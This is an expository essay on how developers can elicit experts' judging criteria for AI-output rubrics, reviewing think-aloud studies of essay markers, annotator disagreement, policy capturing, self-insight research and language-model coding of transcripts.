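*Decision Making while Rating ESL/EFL Writing Tasks* (Cumming, Kantor and Powers, 2002) catalogues the decisions that markers make, as groundwork for a new scoring scheme for the TOEFL, a widely used English test. Ten experienced teachers of English as a second or foreign language each thought aloud while scoring 60 essays from 1 to 6. They received no criteria, so a developer might run a similar study to discover experts' implicit criteria before writing a rubric. Seven experienced markers of native speakers' writing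 then scored 40 essays in the same way.

The final catalogue lists 27 kinds of decision, such as rereading the essay, comparing it with an earlier one, or considering how serious its errors are. In both groups, about 40% of the decisions were about understanding the essay and 60% were about evaluating it. The groups differed more in what they paid attention to, according to a longer account, *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks* (Cumming, Kantor and Powers, 2001).

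| What the decision concerned | Teachers of English learners | Markers of native speakers' writing |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own task (rereading, comparing, settling on a score) | 44% | 38% |
| Ideas and organisation | 20% | 34% |
| Language | 36% | 28% |

A rubric based only on the first group's talk would probably emphasise grammar. Essay quality mattered too, since both groups talked more about ideas and organisation in essays they scored high than in those they scored low. *Do experience and text quality matter for raters' decision-making behaviors?*, which used an adapted version of the catalogue with 28 markers in Turkey, likewise found that essay quality had a larger effect than the marker's experience. A developer who records experts only on poor AI answers may get a long list of errors and little about what makes an answer excellent.

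The recordings also showed that the teachers considered length, a criterion that a questionnaire had mostly missed. When asked to name three qualities of effective exam writing, nine of the ten teachers mentioned organisation, nine mentioned ideas, and only two mentioned the amount of text. But 7.4% of their decisions while marking concerned the amount of text, compared with 4.9% for reasoning, logic and the development of the topic. The teachers might all have named length if asked for a fourth quality, and length takes less time to remark on than logic does. Still, one teacher, Jane, began by pulling the shortest essays out of the pile, before reading them, as "good candidates for getting a score of 1".

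Markers' criteria changed with the task. In a third study, seven teachers, nearly all from the original group, scored notes and summaries that students had written after hearing or reading something. The markers had to check whether the student had understood the source and followed the instructions. Decisions about whether the student had completed the task rose from 1.4% to between 5% and 7%, and Cumming and colleagues had to add an entry to their catalogue for the use of source material. Similarly, a rubric for summaries of patient records would probably have gaps if its criteria came from pharmacists judging drug advice. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the students who wrote the summaries were better at English than the average essay writer, and the markers had learned from the earlier study.

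A more basic weakness of the catalogue is that the ten teachers, who were graduate students and a professor, also transcribed and analysed the recordings. Before they started, they had read an earlier study of the same kind by Cumming, so they had a fair idea of what markers were supposed to say. The seven outside markers are a partial check, since they had no contact with the team and their remarks fitted the same categories. However, some of them seem to have summed up their thoughts after reading instead of voicing them as they read. Cumming and colleagues describe the reports as often "just glimpses" of the criteria that markers used.

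### Scores that come before their reasons

Most people who judge AI outputs for a developer are given criteria, so it matters how markers use a scale. In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) recorded four markers thinking aloud as they each marked 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used to help decide who could settle in Australia. He chose them from a pool of 65 because they were experienced and reliable. The scale had four categories (task fulfilment, presentation, cohesion and grammar), with a description for each score from 0 to 5.

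The scale seemed to work as intended. The markers took the categories in turn, their scores correlated between 0.71 and 0.91, and 89% of their 3,747 comments concerned features that the scale mentions. That last figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because markers who must score grammar will say something about grammar however they arrived at the score. The 89% also includes remarks that only name a category or accompany rereading, which make up about a tenth of the comments in the one category that Lumley breaks down.

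The markers' difficulties are more informative. One marker was scoring a text that was short but, she said, "actually quite good". It fitted the description of a 4 for task fulfilment, but she felt it wasn't enough for a 4. She put off that decision and considered lowering the score for cohesion, then asked herself why she should. She finally cut the score for presentation from 4 to 3 because of a couple of spelling errors, and finished with two 4s and two 3s. It bothered her throughout that the text had too little in it, but the scale has no category for that.

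Lumley concludes that markers form an impression of a text on first reading, and that the scale mainly gives them words to justify their scores. He thinks the need to justify a score can even create criteria. Much of what holds a text together is implicit, but a marker who must defend a score for cohesion needs something to point to. So the markers complained about missing conjunctions, in one case right after saying that the ideas flowed well.

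The spelling errors in the first example do look like a pretext, but the marker's impression rested on an implicit criterion, that a 4 "should have more in it". A test developer could add this criterion to the scale or tell markers to ignore it. She revealed it more clearly when she was struggling than she would have in her routine comments.

In other cases markers followed the wording of the scale. One task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, and two of them instead argued that they deserved to win it. The markers' guidelines encouraged them to tolerate answers that had something to do with the topic.

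| Marker | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant, scored 1 | Irrelevant, scored 1 |
| 2 | Irrelevant, scored 2 | Irrelevant but longer, scored 3 |
| 3 | No comment on relevance | No comment on relevance |
| 4 | No problem with relevance | Irrelevant, scored 2 |

When scoring task fulfilment, Marker 1 thought the second candidate should probably get a 2, and that a 1 seemed harsh. She gave a 1 anyway, because the scale reserves that score for a text that is "entirely inappropriate" to the context. If she had been using the scale only to defend her impression, she would have given a 2. Marker 2 came closer to Lumley's description. She consulted the guidelines, said quietly that she didn't like the criterion, and settled on a score by comparing the text with the previous one.

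Another way to test Lumley's view is to change the scale and see whether markers work differently. Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, had four teachers in Tunisia mark with a holistic scale, which asks for one overall score, and then with a multiple-trait scale, which asks for several. They marked 24 essays in silence and two sets of four while thinking aloud. Their decisions were similar with both scales, and differences between the teachers were the largest source of variation. They agreed more with one another when they gave a single score. These results are what one would expect if the scale has a limited influence on judgement, but four teachers are too few to settle the matter. The higher agreement also doesn't mean the holistic scores were better, since the teachers could all have been responding to length.

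Markers can also keep following a scale long after the job it was meant for. Scott, one of the ten TOEFL markers, noticed that he always looked at content and organisation first and language afterwards, and remarked that he was "working like a machine". Nobody had given him a scale this time, but he still followed a published one that he had used for three or four years, which had separate headings for these things. Annotators who move from one AI developer to another may do the same, and the new developer could then mistake a previous employer's rubric for the annotators' own expertise.

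The claim that markers use rubrics only to justify their scores is therefore too strong, but a rubric is a poor description of how they arrive at those scores. When a marker's impression agrees with the rubric's wording, she will say much the same thing whether she derived the score from the rubric or looked up a reason for it afterwards. Only conflicts between impression and wording can show which she did. In the conflicts Lumley found, markers sometimes followed their impression and sometimes the wording. He had picked texts with surprising scores in the hope of finding problems, so such conflicts are probably rarer in ordinary marking.

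Counting how often markers mention a feature doesn't reliably show how they score. *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment* reports that markers of a speaking test varied a good deal in how often they mentioned different features of language, with no obvious relationship to their scoring. However, *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, a summary of several studies of essay marking, reports that markers who agree closely with others consider different aspects of the essay than markers who agree less. For an AI developer, annotators' comments that match the rubric are weak evidence that the rubric is complete. Developers would learn more from places where an expert hesitates, complains about a criterion, or changes one score to make up for another.

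### Marking aloud and marking in silence

Think-aloud recordings might misrepresent ordinary marking if speaking changes how people mark. In 2011 Barkaoui published an experiment with 60 markers, about half of them experienced teachers and half trainees who had never marked essays. Twenty-five of them marked 12 essays in silence and then 12 others while thinking aloud, first with one kind of scale and two weeks later with the other. The rest marked all their essays in silence.

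The markers' severity when marking silently correlated 0.83 with their severity while thinking aloud, so those who were harsh in one condition were mostly harsh in the other. But 10 of the 50 interactions between marker and condition that Barkaoui tested were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three, so thinking aloud probably made some people harsher or more lenient. Their scores also became slightly less consistent. Nineteen of the 25 said that thinking aloud hadn't affected their scores, and most of them could be right.

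The design makes it hard to tell what caused the changes. Everyone marked in silence first, and nobody had used the scales before, so some of the markers may just have been getting used to them. The essays also differed between conditions. A marker who is strict about paragraphing could seem harsher when thinking aloud because the second set had worse paragraphs. Having half the markers think aloud first, and swapping the two sets of essays, would have dealt with both problems.

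Nine of the 25 markers (6 of the 14 experienced ones and 3 of the other 11) said they couldn't voice all their thoughts. The higher rate among experienced markers fits the idea that practised judgements are harder to report, but with so few markers the difference could easily be chance. Seven of the 25 seemed aware of an audience, although they were recording themselves at home and the instructions told them to act as if they were talking to themselves.

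Barkaoui suggests that reading an essay aloud helps people spot small errors but makes it harder to follow the essay as a whole. If that also happens with AI answers, a pharmacist who reads every sentence aloud may catch a misspelt drug name but miss that the answer addresses the wrong question. A researcher could let her read in silence and speak when she has a thought, though the recording would have longer gaps.

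### Why annotators disagree

Annotators label texts for training or testing language technology. Their labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", are often simpler than essay scores, but annotators still disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups the causes into problems with the task (such as unclear guidelines or careless work), ambiguity in the text, and differences in annotators' perspectives.

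The labels alone often can't show which cause is responsible. For Lumley's house essays, the recordings explain part of what the scores leave open. Markers 1 and 2 saw the same problem but read the guideline differently. Marker 4 objected to the second candidate's answer but not to the first, which had the same fault, so he may have overlooked it the first time. Marker 3 said nothing about relevance, so her recording doesn't show whether she missed the problem or found both answers acceptable.

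Annotation researchers have mostly asked annotators for written reasons or interviewed them afterwards, instead of recording them as they work. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, for example, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues had crowd workers give a written rationale when judging whether web pages were relevant to a search, and collected roughly 25,000 judgements. Written rationales scale much better than thinking aloud, but if annotators behave like Lumley's markers, they may choose a label first and then fit the rationale to the guideline's wording.

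Another approach is to ask annotators what they think a text means rather than why they chose a label. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages annotated just under 3,000 Reddit comments in the context of their threads. They answered structured questions about whom a comment concerned, what it implied about those people, and what attitude its writer took. Suppose a comment reads "They'll be running the country soon" (an invented example). One annotator might take "they" to mean refugees and label the comment toxic, while another takes it to mean a political party and doesn't. Their answers would show that they disagree about what the comment means, though they may have the same standard for toxicity.

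Schouten and colleagues conclude that apparent disagreements often reflect defensible alternative interpretations rather than noise. Their evidence is better than labels alone could provide, but an annotator can reach a defensible interpretation by accident. For example, someone might pick the political party only because they skipped the previous comment in the thread. A think-aloud recording could help distinguish these cases, since a person who weighs two readings aloud is clearly not just being careless.

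Some disagreement comes from the labels. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined emotion labels for 1,677 sentence-length passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and compared the patterns with those in two other datasets. Emotion categories overlapped, and annotators differed in how broadly they used a label and where they drew the line between neighbouring ones. Missing answers could also look like disagreement. Patterns in the labels can show that one annotator uses "sadness" more freely than another, but not whether she sees more sadness in the story or defines the word more loosely.

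Interviews have given some insight into why annotators choose different labels. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) describes a study by Patton and colleagues in which people labelled gang-related tweets and then discussed their work. Annotators from the communities discussed in the tweets relied more on their own experience than graduate students did, and chose different labels. They may well have understood references that the students missed. However, local people would be expected to cite local knowledge whether or not it affected their labels, which is the weakness Nisbett and Wilson saw in reasons given afterwards. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) used interviews with experts to develop a questionnaire about how people label hate speech, then tried it on 170 annotators. The answers were related to the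 labels people chose, as well as to traits such as age and personality. Such a questionnaire can help predict who will disagree, but it doesn't record what anyone was thinking about a particular post.

Knowing why annotators disagree helps a developer decide how to respond. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend removing disagreement that comes from slips and unclear instructions, and keeping disagreement that comes from real differences in judgement. Recording a few annotators as they think aloud about the items where labels conflict most would be an affordable way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, at least when the annotators mention what divides them.

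Tightening the guideline until everyone agrees is riskier. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA worked hard to get annotators to label violence on television consistently. They succeeded, but their definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have recognised that result as a judgement about violence.

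## Whether the criteria experts state are the ones they use

One of Lumley's essay markers was bothered that a text had too little in it, but she took the point off for spelling. Someone who tallied her remarks would have listed spelling among her criteria, while her scores over many essays might have shown that length mattered more. To compare what experts say with what affects their judgement, a researcher has to measure the first from the transcripts and the second from the scores.

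### Turning talk into counts

An analyst first divides the transcript into segments that each hold one idea. In the pharmacist's transcript, "nice table" would be one segment and "Restart when, though? Doesn't say" another. The analyst then gives each segment a code from a list, such as "safety", "completeness" or "presentation", following written rules for doubtful cases.

It is best to fix the list of codes before the main coding starts, because an analyst who makes up codes while reading can keep adjusting them until the transcripts support what she already believed. But a list written without looking at any transcripts will have no code for things she didn't think of, such as the pharmacist's wish for a different antibiotic. A sensible compromise is to develop the codes on a few transcripts, apply them unchanged to the rest, and read whatever ends up under "other".

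Two people then code the same segments separately. Suppose they decide for each of 100 segments whether it concerns accuracy:

| | Second coder: accuracy | Second coder: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: accuracy | 65 | 5 |
| First coder: something else | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 85 segments, or 0.85 of the total. However, they would often agree even if they were guessing. The first coder chooses "accuracy" 70% of the time and the second 75%. Guessing at those rates, they would both choose it 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of the time and both reject it 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the time, which adds up to 0.60. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

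κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Each rare code needs its own kappa, because the overall kappa can be good even when coders agree poorly about criteria that experts seldom mention. For example, if two coders each mark five of 100 segments as remarks about length, and three of these are the same, they agree on 96 segments, but kappa for that code is only 0.58.

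Even a perfect kappa shows only that the coders understood the remarks in the same way.

### Letting a language model do the coding

Wurgaft and colleagues checked the automated coding in their arithmetic-game study by having two team members code 50 trials by hand, turning each transcript into a diagram of the arithmetic steps the player had considered. Seven language models coded the same trials, and the researchers measured agreement by how much one diagram would have to change to match another. Models and people agreed moderately. Every model agreed with the people less than the people agreed with each other, although the results for the best three models overlapped a good deal with the human ones.

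Software also helped the models by checking each diagram for impossible steps, such as using a number the player didn't have, and sending it back for correction up to five times. The models wouldn't have that help with a pharmacist's transcript, because no such check exists for whether "nice table" is praise. The diagrams couldn't represent some remarks, such as "There has to be some multiplication here". The researchers threw out 1,240 of 6,400 trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game, a problem that automated coding can't fix.

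*Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning Think-Aloud Protocol* (2026) tested three language models on coding 600 remarks by university students who were thinking aloud in mathematics and biology. The models had to recognise six things, including setting a subgoal and judging one's own understanding. They did better on mathematics than on biology. Results were most consistent for remarks about working through a problem, but accuracy on students' judgements of their own learning depended heavily on the task. Adding worked examples to the prompt significantly reduced accuracy for subgoals.

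An expert's "hm, not sure about that" resembles a student's judgement of their own understanding, and it may be the most useful remark in the recording for someone looking for weak spots in oversight. The models in this study (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) date from 2024, and newer ones probably code transcripts better. But a developer should still have people code a sample of the experts' own transcripts and compare the model's coding with theirs separately for each code, since good results on one task or code didn't guarantee good results on another.

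### Working backwards from the scores

To find out which features affect an expert's scores, researchers can use a method called policy capturing, where "policy" means the way a person weighs information. Suppose a pharmacist scores 200 AI answers. The developer measures the accuracy, length and number of citations of each answer and puts everything on a common scale, on which 0 is average and +1 is one standard deviation above average. A regression then finds the weights that come closest to reproducing her scores:

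score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length + w₃ × citations + error

The pharmacist doesn't have to explain anything, or even know which features the developer measured.

*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) lists people whose judgements researchers had modelled as weighted sums, including loan officers, admissions committees, literary critics and trout hatchery employees. These models accounted for most of the predictable variation in the judgements.

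A weighted sum can predict experts' judgments well without describing how they made them. Slovic and colleagues cite a demonstration by Dawes and Corrigan that weighted sums fit well whenever more of a feature consistently raises (or lowers) the outcome and the measurements contain error, even if the weights are far from the best ones. For example, a weighted sum might predict most of a pharmacist's choices even if she doesn't add anything up, but rejects every unsafe answer and then picks the shortest of the rest.

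Regression weights become unreliable when features are correlated. *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978) gives an example from an experiment by Schmitt with four strongly correlated features. Each feature had a moderate positive correlation with the outcome (0.42 to 0.53), but the regression weights were 0.63, −0.15, 0.16 and 0.40. Someone who read these weights as measures of importance would conclude that the second feature counted against an option. In AI answers, length and number of citations are likely to be correlated, because a longer answer has room for more references. A developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing or writing answers in which the features vary independently.

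The weight a regression gives to length may reflect some other feature that nobody measured. If long answers contain more safety warnings and the pharmacist judging them likes warnings, length will get weight in the regression because of the warnings. The method also needs many judgements from each person, which makes it expensive with experts.

### Whether people know their own weights

Researchers can ask a judge to state her weights, for instance by dividing 100 points among the features, and compare these with the weights fitted to her judgments. The literature up to Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, suggested that stated weights were usually poor, according to John and Edwards. They thought later research contradicted this, and complained that influential papers, including Nisbett and Wilson's,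 kept repeating the old view.

In their own experiments, 17 students learned to price imaginary diamonds. Each diamond had ratings for cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, and in the first experiment the price came from a formula:

price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + random error

The students guessed the prices of 100 diamonds, seeing the true price after each guess, and then said how important each rating was. Prices calculated from their stated weights were close to prices calculated from the true weights. John and Edwards called this strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes.

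The students may instead have been reporting what they had learned about diamonds. Three of the nine students in the first experiment stated weights that did not fit how they had priced the last 50 diamonds. It is also easy to score well on this measure, since equal weights for all four ratings would have produced a correlation of 0.73 with the true prices. A pharmacist could similarly state her profession's priorities correctly without following them late in a long shift.

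People may also know more about their judgement policies than they can put into numbers. In a 1989 article and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty studied whether people could pick out their own policy from a set that included other people's. People recognised their policies better than they could state them. This makes sense, because hardly anyone has practice in saying that clarity counts for 15% of a judgement. A developer could borrow the idea by showing a pharmacist several profiles of how people weigh accuracy, length and citations, and asking which one is hers.

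In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They recognised the policies they had stated no better than those researchers had fitted to their decisions. In a second study, 30 family doctors chose which information to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the pattern of what had affected their decisions.

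The researchers suggested that doctors may know how much attention they pay to each piece of information. This fits Ericsson and Simon's claim that people can report what they pay attention to. If so, a transcript is an unreliable guide to how much weight each piece of information carries, because a doctor can look at something in every case and rarely let it change her mind.

The most favourable evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Members of the public made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with nine features of each option set out in a table. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.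 The researchers also described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44.

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature and only had to remember which one. With these people excluded, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out the weights from a chooser's decisions, and these observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Bellows had found that outsiders were about as accurate as the people who made the judgements, so the newer experiments challenge the view that people merely guess at their own reasons.

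Morris and colleagues criticise the older studies for assuming that everyone uses a weighted sum. Only 40% of their participants seemed to use one with graded weights and values, and the rest used shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every feature they cared about. A study that fits the wrong kind of model will underestimate how well people know their own way of judging.

However, an AI answer doesn't come with its features listed in a table. People choosing a home saw rows labeled "size" and "traffic", and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. A pharmacist reading two answers may never think of length as a feature. Morris and colleagues consider it plausible that people are less aware of a feature's influence when nobody points out the feature. Their result is therefore probably close to the best one could expect from annotators. It also concerns the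 weights people gave when asked, not how often they mentioned a feature.

### Why mentions make poor weights

Suppose a developer records a pharmacist thinking aloud as she scores many AI answers, and also uses her scores to estimate how much weight she gives each criterion.

| Criterion | Fitted weight | Transcripts that mention it | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 90% | 0.58 |
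| Length | 0.40 | 5% | 0.03 |
| Citations | 0.10 | 60% | 0.39 |

Each share in the last column is a percentage divided by the total of all the percentages, 155. If the developer treats these shares as weights, the pharmacist appears to care about accuracy and citations and to ignore length.

Suppose there are two new answers. Answer A is more accurate, shorter and better cited than average, so its features are +1, −1 and +1. Answer B is long but otherwise average, so its features are 0, +1 and 0.

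| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.45 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Shares of mentions | 0.58 − 0.03 + 0.39 = 0.94 | 0.03 |

The fitted weights predict that the pharmacist will score B higher, and the mentions predict that she will score A much higher. Most patients would be better off with A, so a developer might well prefer the standards she talks about. But the mentions would not help explain why a reward model trained on her scores favours long answers.

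How often an expert mentions a criterion can differ from how much it affects their scores. A pharmacist may check the citations in most answers and nearly always find them acceptable, so each check produces a remark but hardly any change a score. A dangerous dose might turn up in only 3 answers out of 100 but decide the score every time. Counting mentions would rank it near the bottom of the pharmacist's criteria.

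Length may also affect the pharmacist's judgment without her mentioning it. A long answer can seem thorough, so she will call it thorough, and the coder will record the remark under completeness. She may not notice the length, or she may notice it and not say so because she doesn't want to be on record as preferring an answer for being long.

Mentioning a feature doesn't show whether the expert liked it, unless someone codes the comment for that. "That's a lot of text" could be praise or a complaint, and the calculation above assumes that more of every feature is better.

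Developers can reduce some of these errors by counting only remarks the expert connects to a verdict, such as "no, you don't monitor that, you stop it". They can also ask her to rate the importance of each criterion afterwards, as Morris and colleagues did. Neither step helps with a feature she never noticed.

### Predicting choices from talk

Adding up mentions of a criterion across all the answers also loses the link between each remark and the choice it came with. Researchers can keep that link by testing whether what someone says during a choice predicts that choice. The large studies that do this are about choices involving money rather than AI outputs.

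Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, collected 44,038 pairs of transcripts and choices from people thinking aloud about risky options. Language models that analysed the talk predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did, and needed only a few examples to make predictions about new people. The result is good evidence that talk contains information about choices, but predicting a choice is less impressive when the transcript reveals it, as the pharmacist's does by ending with "Okay. B". Removing those words might not be enough, because someone who decided early may spend the rest of the recording arguing for her decision.

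In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people each make 20 choices between lotteries, such as a 0.1% chance of €6,000 or a 0.2% chance of €3,000, and type an explanation after each one. The researchers had listed 47 possible reasons in advance, each with a rule for which lottery it favours. "Maximum outcome", for example, favours the lottery with the larger top prize. A language model rated its confidence that each reason was present in an explanation. When the researchers counted each identified reason as a vote for the lottery it favoured, the winning lottery was the one the person had chosen in 95% of trials.

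The researchers picked the confidence cut-off using the same data, but this hardly matters because accuracy was about the same for cut-offs anywhere from 20 to 80. It matters more that people wrote their explanations after choosing, so they could select reasons that fitted the choice, much as some of Wu's crowd workers found reasons to praise a reply they had rejected. One would expect a 95% match whether people were honestly recalling their reasons or coming up with plausible ones afterwards.

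The model also identified suspiciously many reasons, a median of seven per trial, in explanations with a median length of 27 words. If someone writes that they took the safer lottery, the model may credit them with every reason for being cautious, whether or not they thought of it. The vote will then be right even if most of the individual reasons are wrong.

Fuławka and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they used the reasons given in some trials to predict choices in others, without using any explanations from those other trials. Accuracy fell to between 65% and 77%, compared with 73% to 75% for prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice. Accuracy was 65% whether the predictions were based on the reasons a particular person tended to give or on how common each reason was overall. It rose to 76% when they were based on the reasons people gave for the particular problem.

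If experts are similar, a developer may learn more by recording many pharmacists on each type of question than by profiling one pharmacist in detail. However, the lotteries apparently varied much more than the people did, and pharmacists from different specialities might differ more from one another.

In this test, stated reasons also did slightly better (by 0 to 3.5 percentage points) than a list of every reason consistent with the person's choices, even though their effective list was much shorter (about 25 reasons instead of 40). So the explanations seem to have helped rule out some reasons that matched the choices only by coincidence.

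Think-aloud transcripts can also help narrow down models of a person's judgement. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs to imitate each of 72 people choosing between gambles. The model worked from either the choices alone or the choices and transcripts. With transcripts, the best program fitted ten other choices better for 60% of the people, and the average improvement was significant. Adding transcripts also changed the best program's family for 69% of the people, in many cases from programs that compare the two gambles directly to programs that first work out an overall value for each.

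Some of this switching could be chance. Several programs may fit so few choices about equally well, so a second search without transcripts might also have ended in a different family. The search also used the ten choices to select programs, so they weren't a completely fresh test, although this was true with and without transcripts. The experiment still shows a useful way to combine the methods. A developer who can't tell from the scores whether a pharmacist adds up merits or first rejects unsafe answers could look in her transcripts for signs of either.

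### Changing one feature

A stated reason can predict an expert's choices perfectly without causing any of them. Suppose a pharmacist says "more thorough" whenever she chooses the longer answer, and never otherwise. She may be responding to length, to the extra facts in long answers, or to a confident tone that tends to come with both. More transcripts of the same kind won't show which, and neither will a more accurate language model.

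As with the neat table, the developer can test this by changing the answer. The developer could lengthen answer B by restating its advice without adding facts, then show the padded version to a random half of the pharmacists and the original to the rest. If the first group chooses B more often, the padding affects their choices, whatever reasons they give.

If pharmacists call an answer "thorough" more often when it is padded, the word is partly a sign of length, and a developer has reason to distrust it in other transcripts. If padding changes their choices but not what they say, they are using length as a criterion and thinking aloud doesn't reveal it. The developer could also remove the citations from an answer. If pharmacists complain about the missing citations but choose the answer just as often, citations are a stated criterion with little influence on these choices.

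Changing only the length of an answer is difficult because padding can also make it clearer or more tedious, so a careful developer would pad answers in more than one way. The effect of length may also depend on the other answer. For example, length might matter only when both answers are accurate. Because a pharmacist who sees both the padded and unpadded versions may notice the change, the experiment mostly shows what influences pharmacists as a group, as the stockings experiment did for shoppers.

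A few researchers have started to change how people choose and check whether their think-aloud reports change too. In *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols*, people thought aloud while choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In one experiment they chose freely, and in another they received instructions about how to choose. Language models rated whether people talked about each option as a whole or about one attribute at a time, and the ratings reflected the shift in strategy. This is encouraging, but people who have just heard which strategy to use can easily talk as if they are using it.

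Morris and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the researcher alters people's choices in a way that is hard for them to guess. They suggest using subtle visual cues, which earlier experiments had shown to influence such choices. If people could accurately report how a cue had changed their choices, it would be hard to dismiss their reports as guesses. For a pharmacist, the cue might be bold type on a harmless sentence in one of the answers.

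## Turning what experts say into rubrics

A rubric should let other people, or an AI model, judge new answers about as well as a careful expert would. It doesn't have to reproduce preferences that experts don't notice in themselves, such as a liking for long answers.

### From a remark to a rubric item

In principle, turning expert judgments into a rubric takes four steps. Experts judge real AI outputs while thinking aloud. An analyst codes their remarks, then turns recurring criteria into rubric items. Finally, experts who took no part in the recordings apply the items to new outputs, which shows whether the items make sense to people who didn't come up with them.

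The pharmacist's remark "Restart when, though? Doesn't say" might become the rubric item "says when to restart any drug that the patient has to stop". Information can be lost at every step from remark to rubric item. Experts mostly comment on the answers they are shown, so if none of the answers recommends a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, probably nobody will mention pregnancy. Coding then removes detail. An analyst who files the restart remark under "completeness" and later works from the codes alone may write "the answer is complete", which doesn't help the next judge. Keeping only the criteria that recur removes personal quirks, but also good ideas that only one expert had, such as changing the antibiotic.

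The most harmful mistakes may come from how an item is worded, because experts leave out conditions that are obvious to them. For example, some drugs should never be restarted. A correct answer about one of them would lose points under the item that requires a restart date, even though the pharmacist whose comment inspired the item wouldn't have objected to the answer. If the developer also used the scores as a reward in training, the model could learn to add restart dates that patients shouldn't follow.

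When new experts apply the rubric items, they may reach a verdict first and then find items to fit it, as some of Lumley's essay markers did with their scale. Two experts scoring an item the same way is evidence that the item is clear, but not that it matters.

### Checklists from experts and models

Each published study covers only part of the process of turning what experts say into rubrics. *Think Together and Work Better* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2025) presents InteractEval, a system that uses what the paper calls think-aloud remarks from people and language models to build checklists for scoring text.

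The experts were two journalism specialists and two university lecturers who teach English writing. On video calls, they read four news articles with summaries, along with a definition of one quality, such as coherence, and each summary's existing score for that quality. They then talked about why the summaries had received those scores. Four language models got the same material and a prompt to write down what to keep in mind when rating summaries. GPT-4 merged the remarks, picked out at most five themes and turned them into yes-or-no questions. The coherence checklist has nine questions, including whether the summary presents information in a logical order and whether its pronouns are clear. A model answers these questions about each new summary, and the share of yes answers becomes a score from 1 to 5.

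Chu and colleagues tested the checklists on samples from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that people had scored on four qualities. When GPT-4 answered the checklist questions, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.72 with the human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method that used GPT-4. InteractEval also beat the earlier methods on essays by learners of English. The comparisons between different checklists are of more lasting interest than these scores, because GPT-4 is several generations old and a current model might need less help from a checklist.

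Checklists based on remarks from both people and models did better on average than those based on either group alone. They significantly beat both only on consistency, or how well the summary matches the facts in the article. On fluency, they significantly beat the models' checklists but not the people's. Chu and colleagues also conclude that people are better at identifying what makes a text coherent and fluent, and models at identifying what makes it faithful to its source, although none of the differences between the people's and the models' checklists was statistically significant.

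The experts weren't thinking aloud in the usual sense. Other people had already scored the summaries, and the experts had to come up with reasons for those scores, which is Level 3 speech. Their reasons might not match those of the original raters, or the ones they would have had if they had done the scoring themselves. Chu and colleagues value the method because it encourages "divergent thinking", which sounds more like brainstorming. They also acknowledge that the language models were only responding to prompts, and that they call this thinking aloud for convenience.

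The study doesn't show that talking helped, because it had no comparison group of experts who wrote down criteria instead. Much of the gain could have come from the scored examples that the experts and models had seen, since the researchers behind the earlier checklist method had worked from definitions alone. Brainstorming may still be a good way to write a checklist.

### Criteria that change as people grade

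In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) recorded nine people thinking aloud as they evaluated AI outputs. The participants had experience building products on language models and spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and looks for automatic checks that reproduce those grades. The outputs came from a model that had to identify up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

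Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by requiring that everything the model picked out be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of it be. Another had to rethink the rule about hashtags after noticing that some outputs included the hashtag and others just the name, such as "Nike" for #Nike. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

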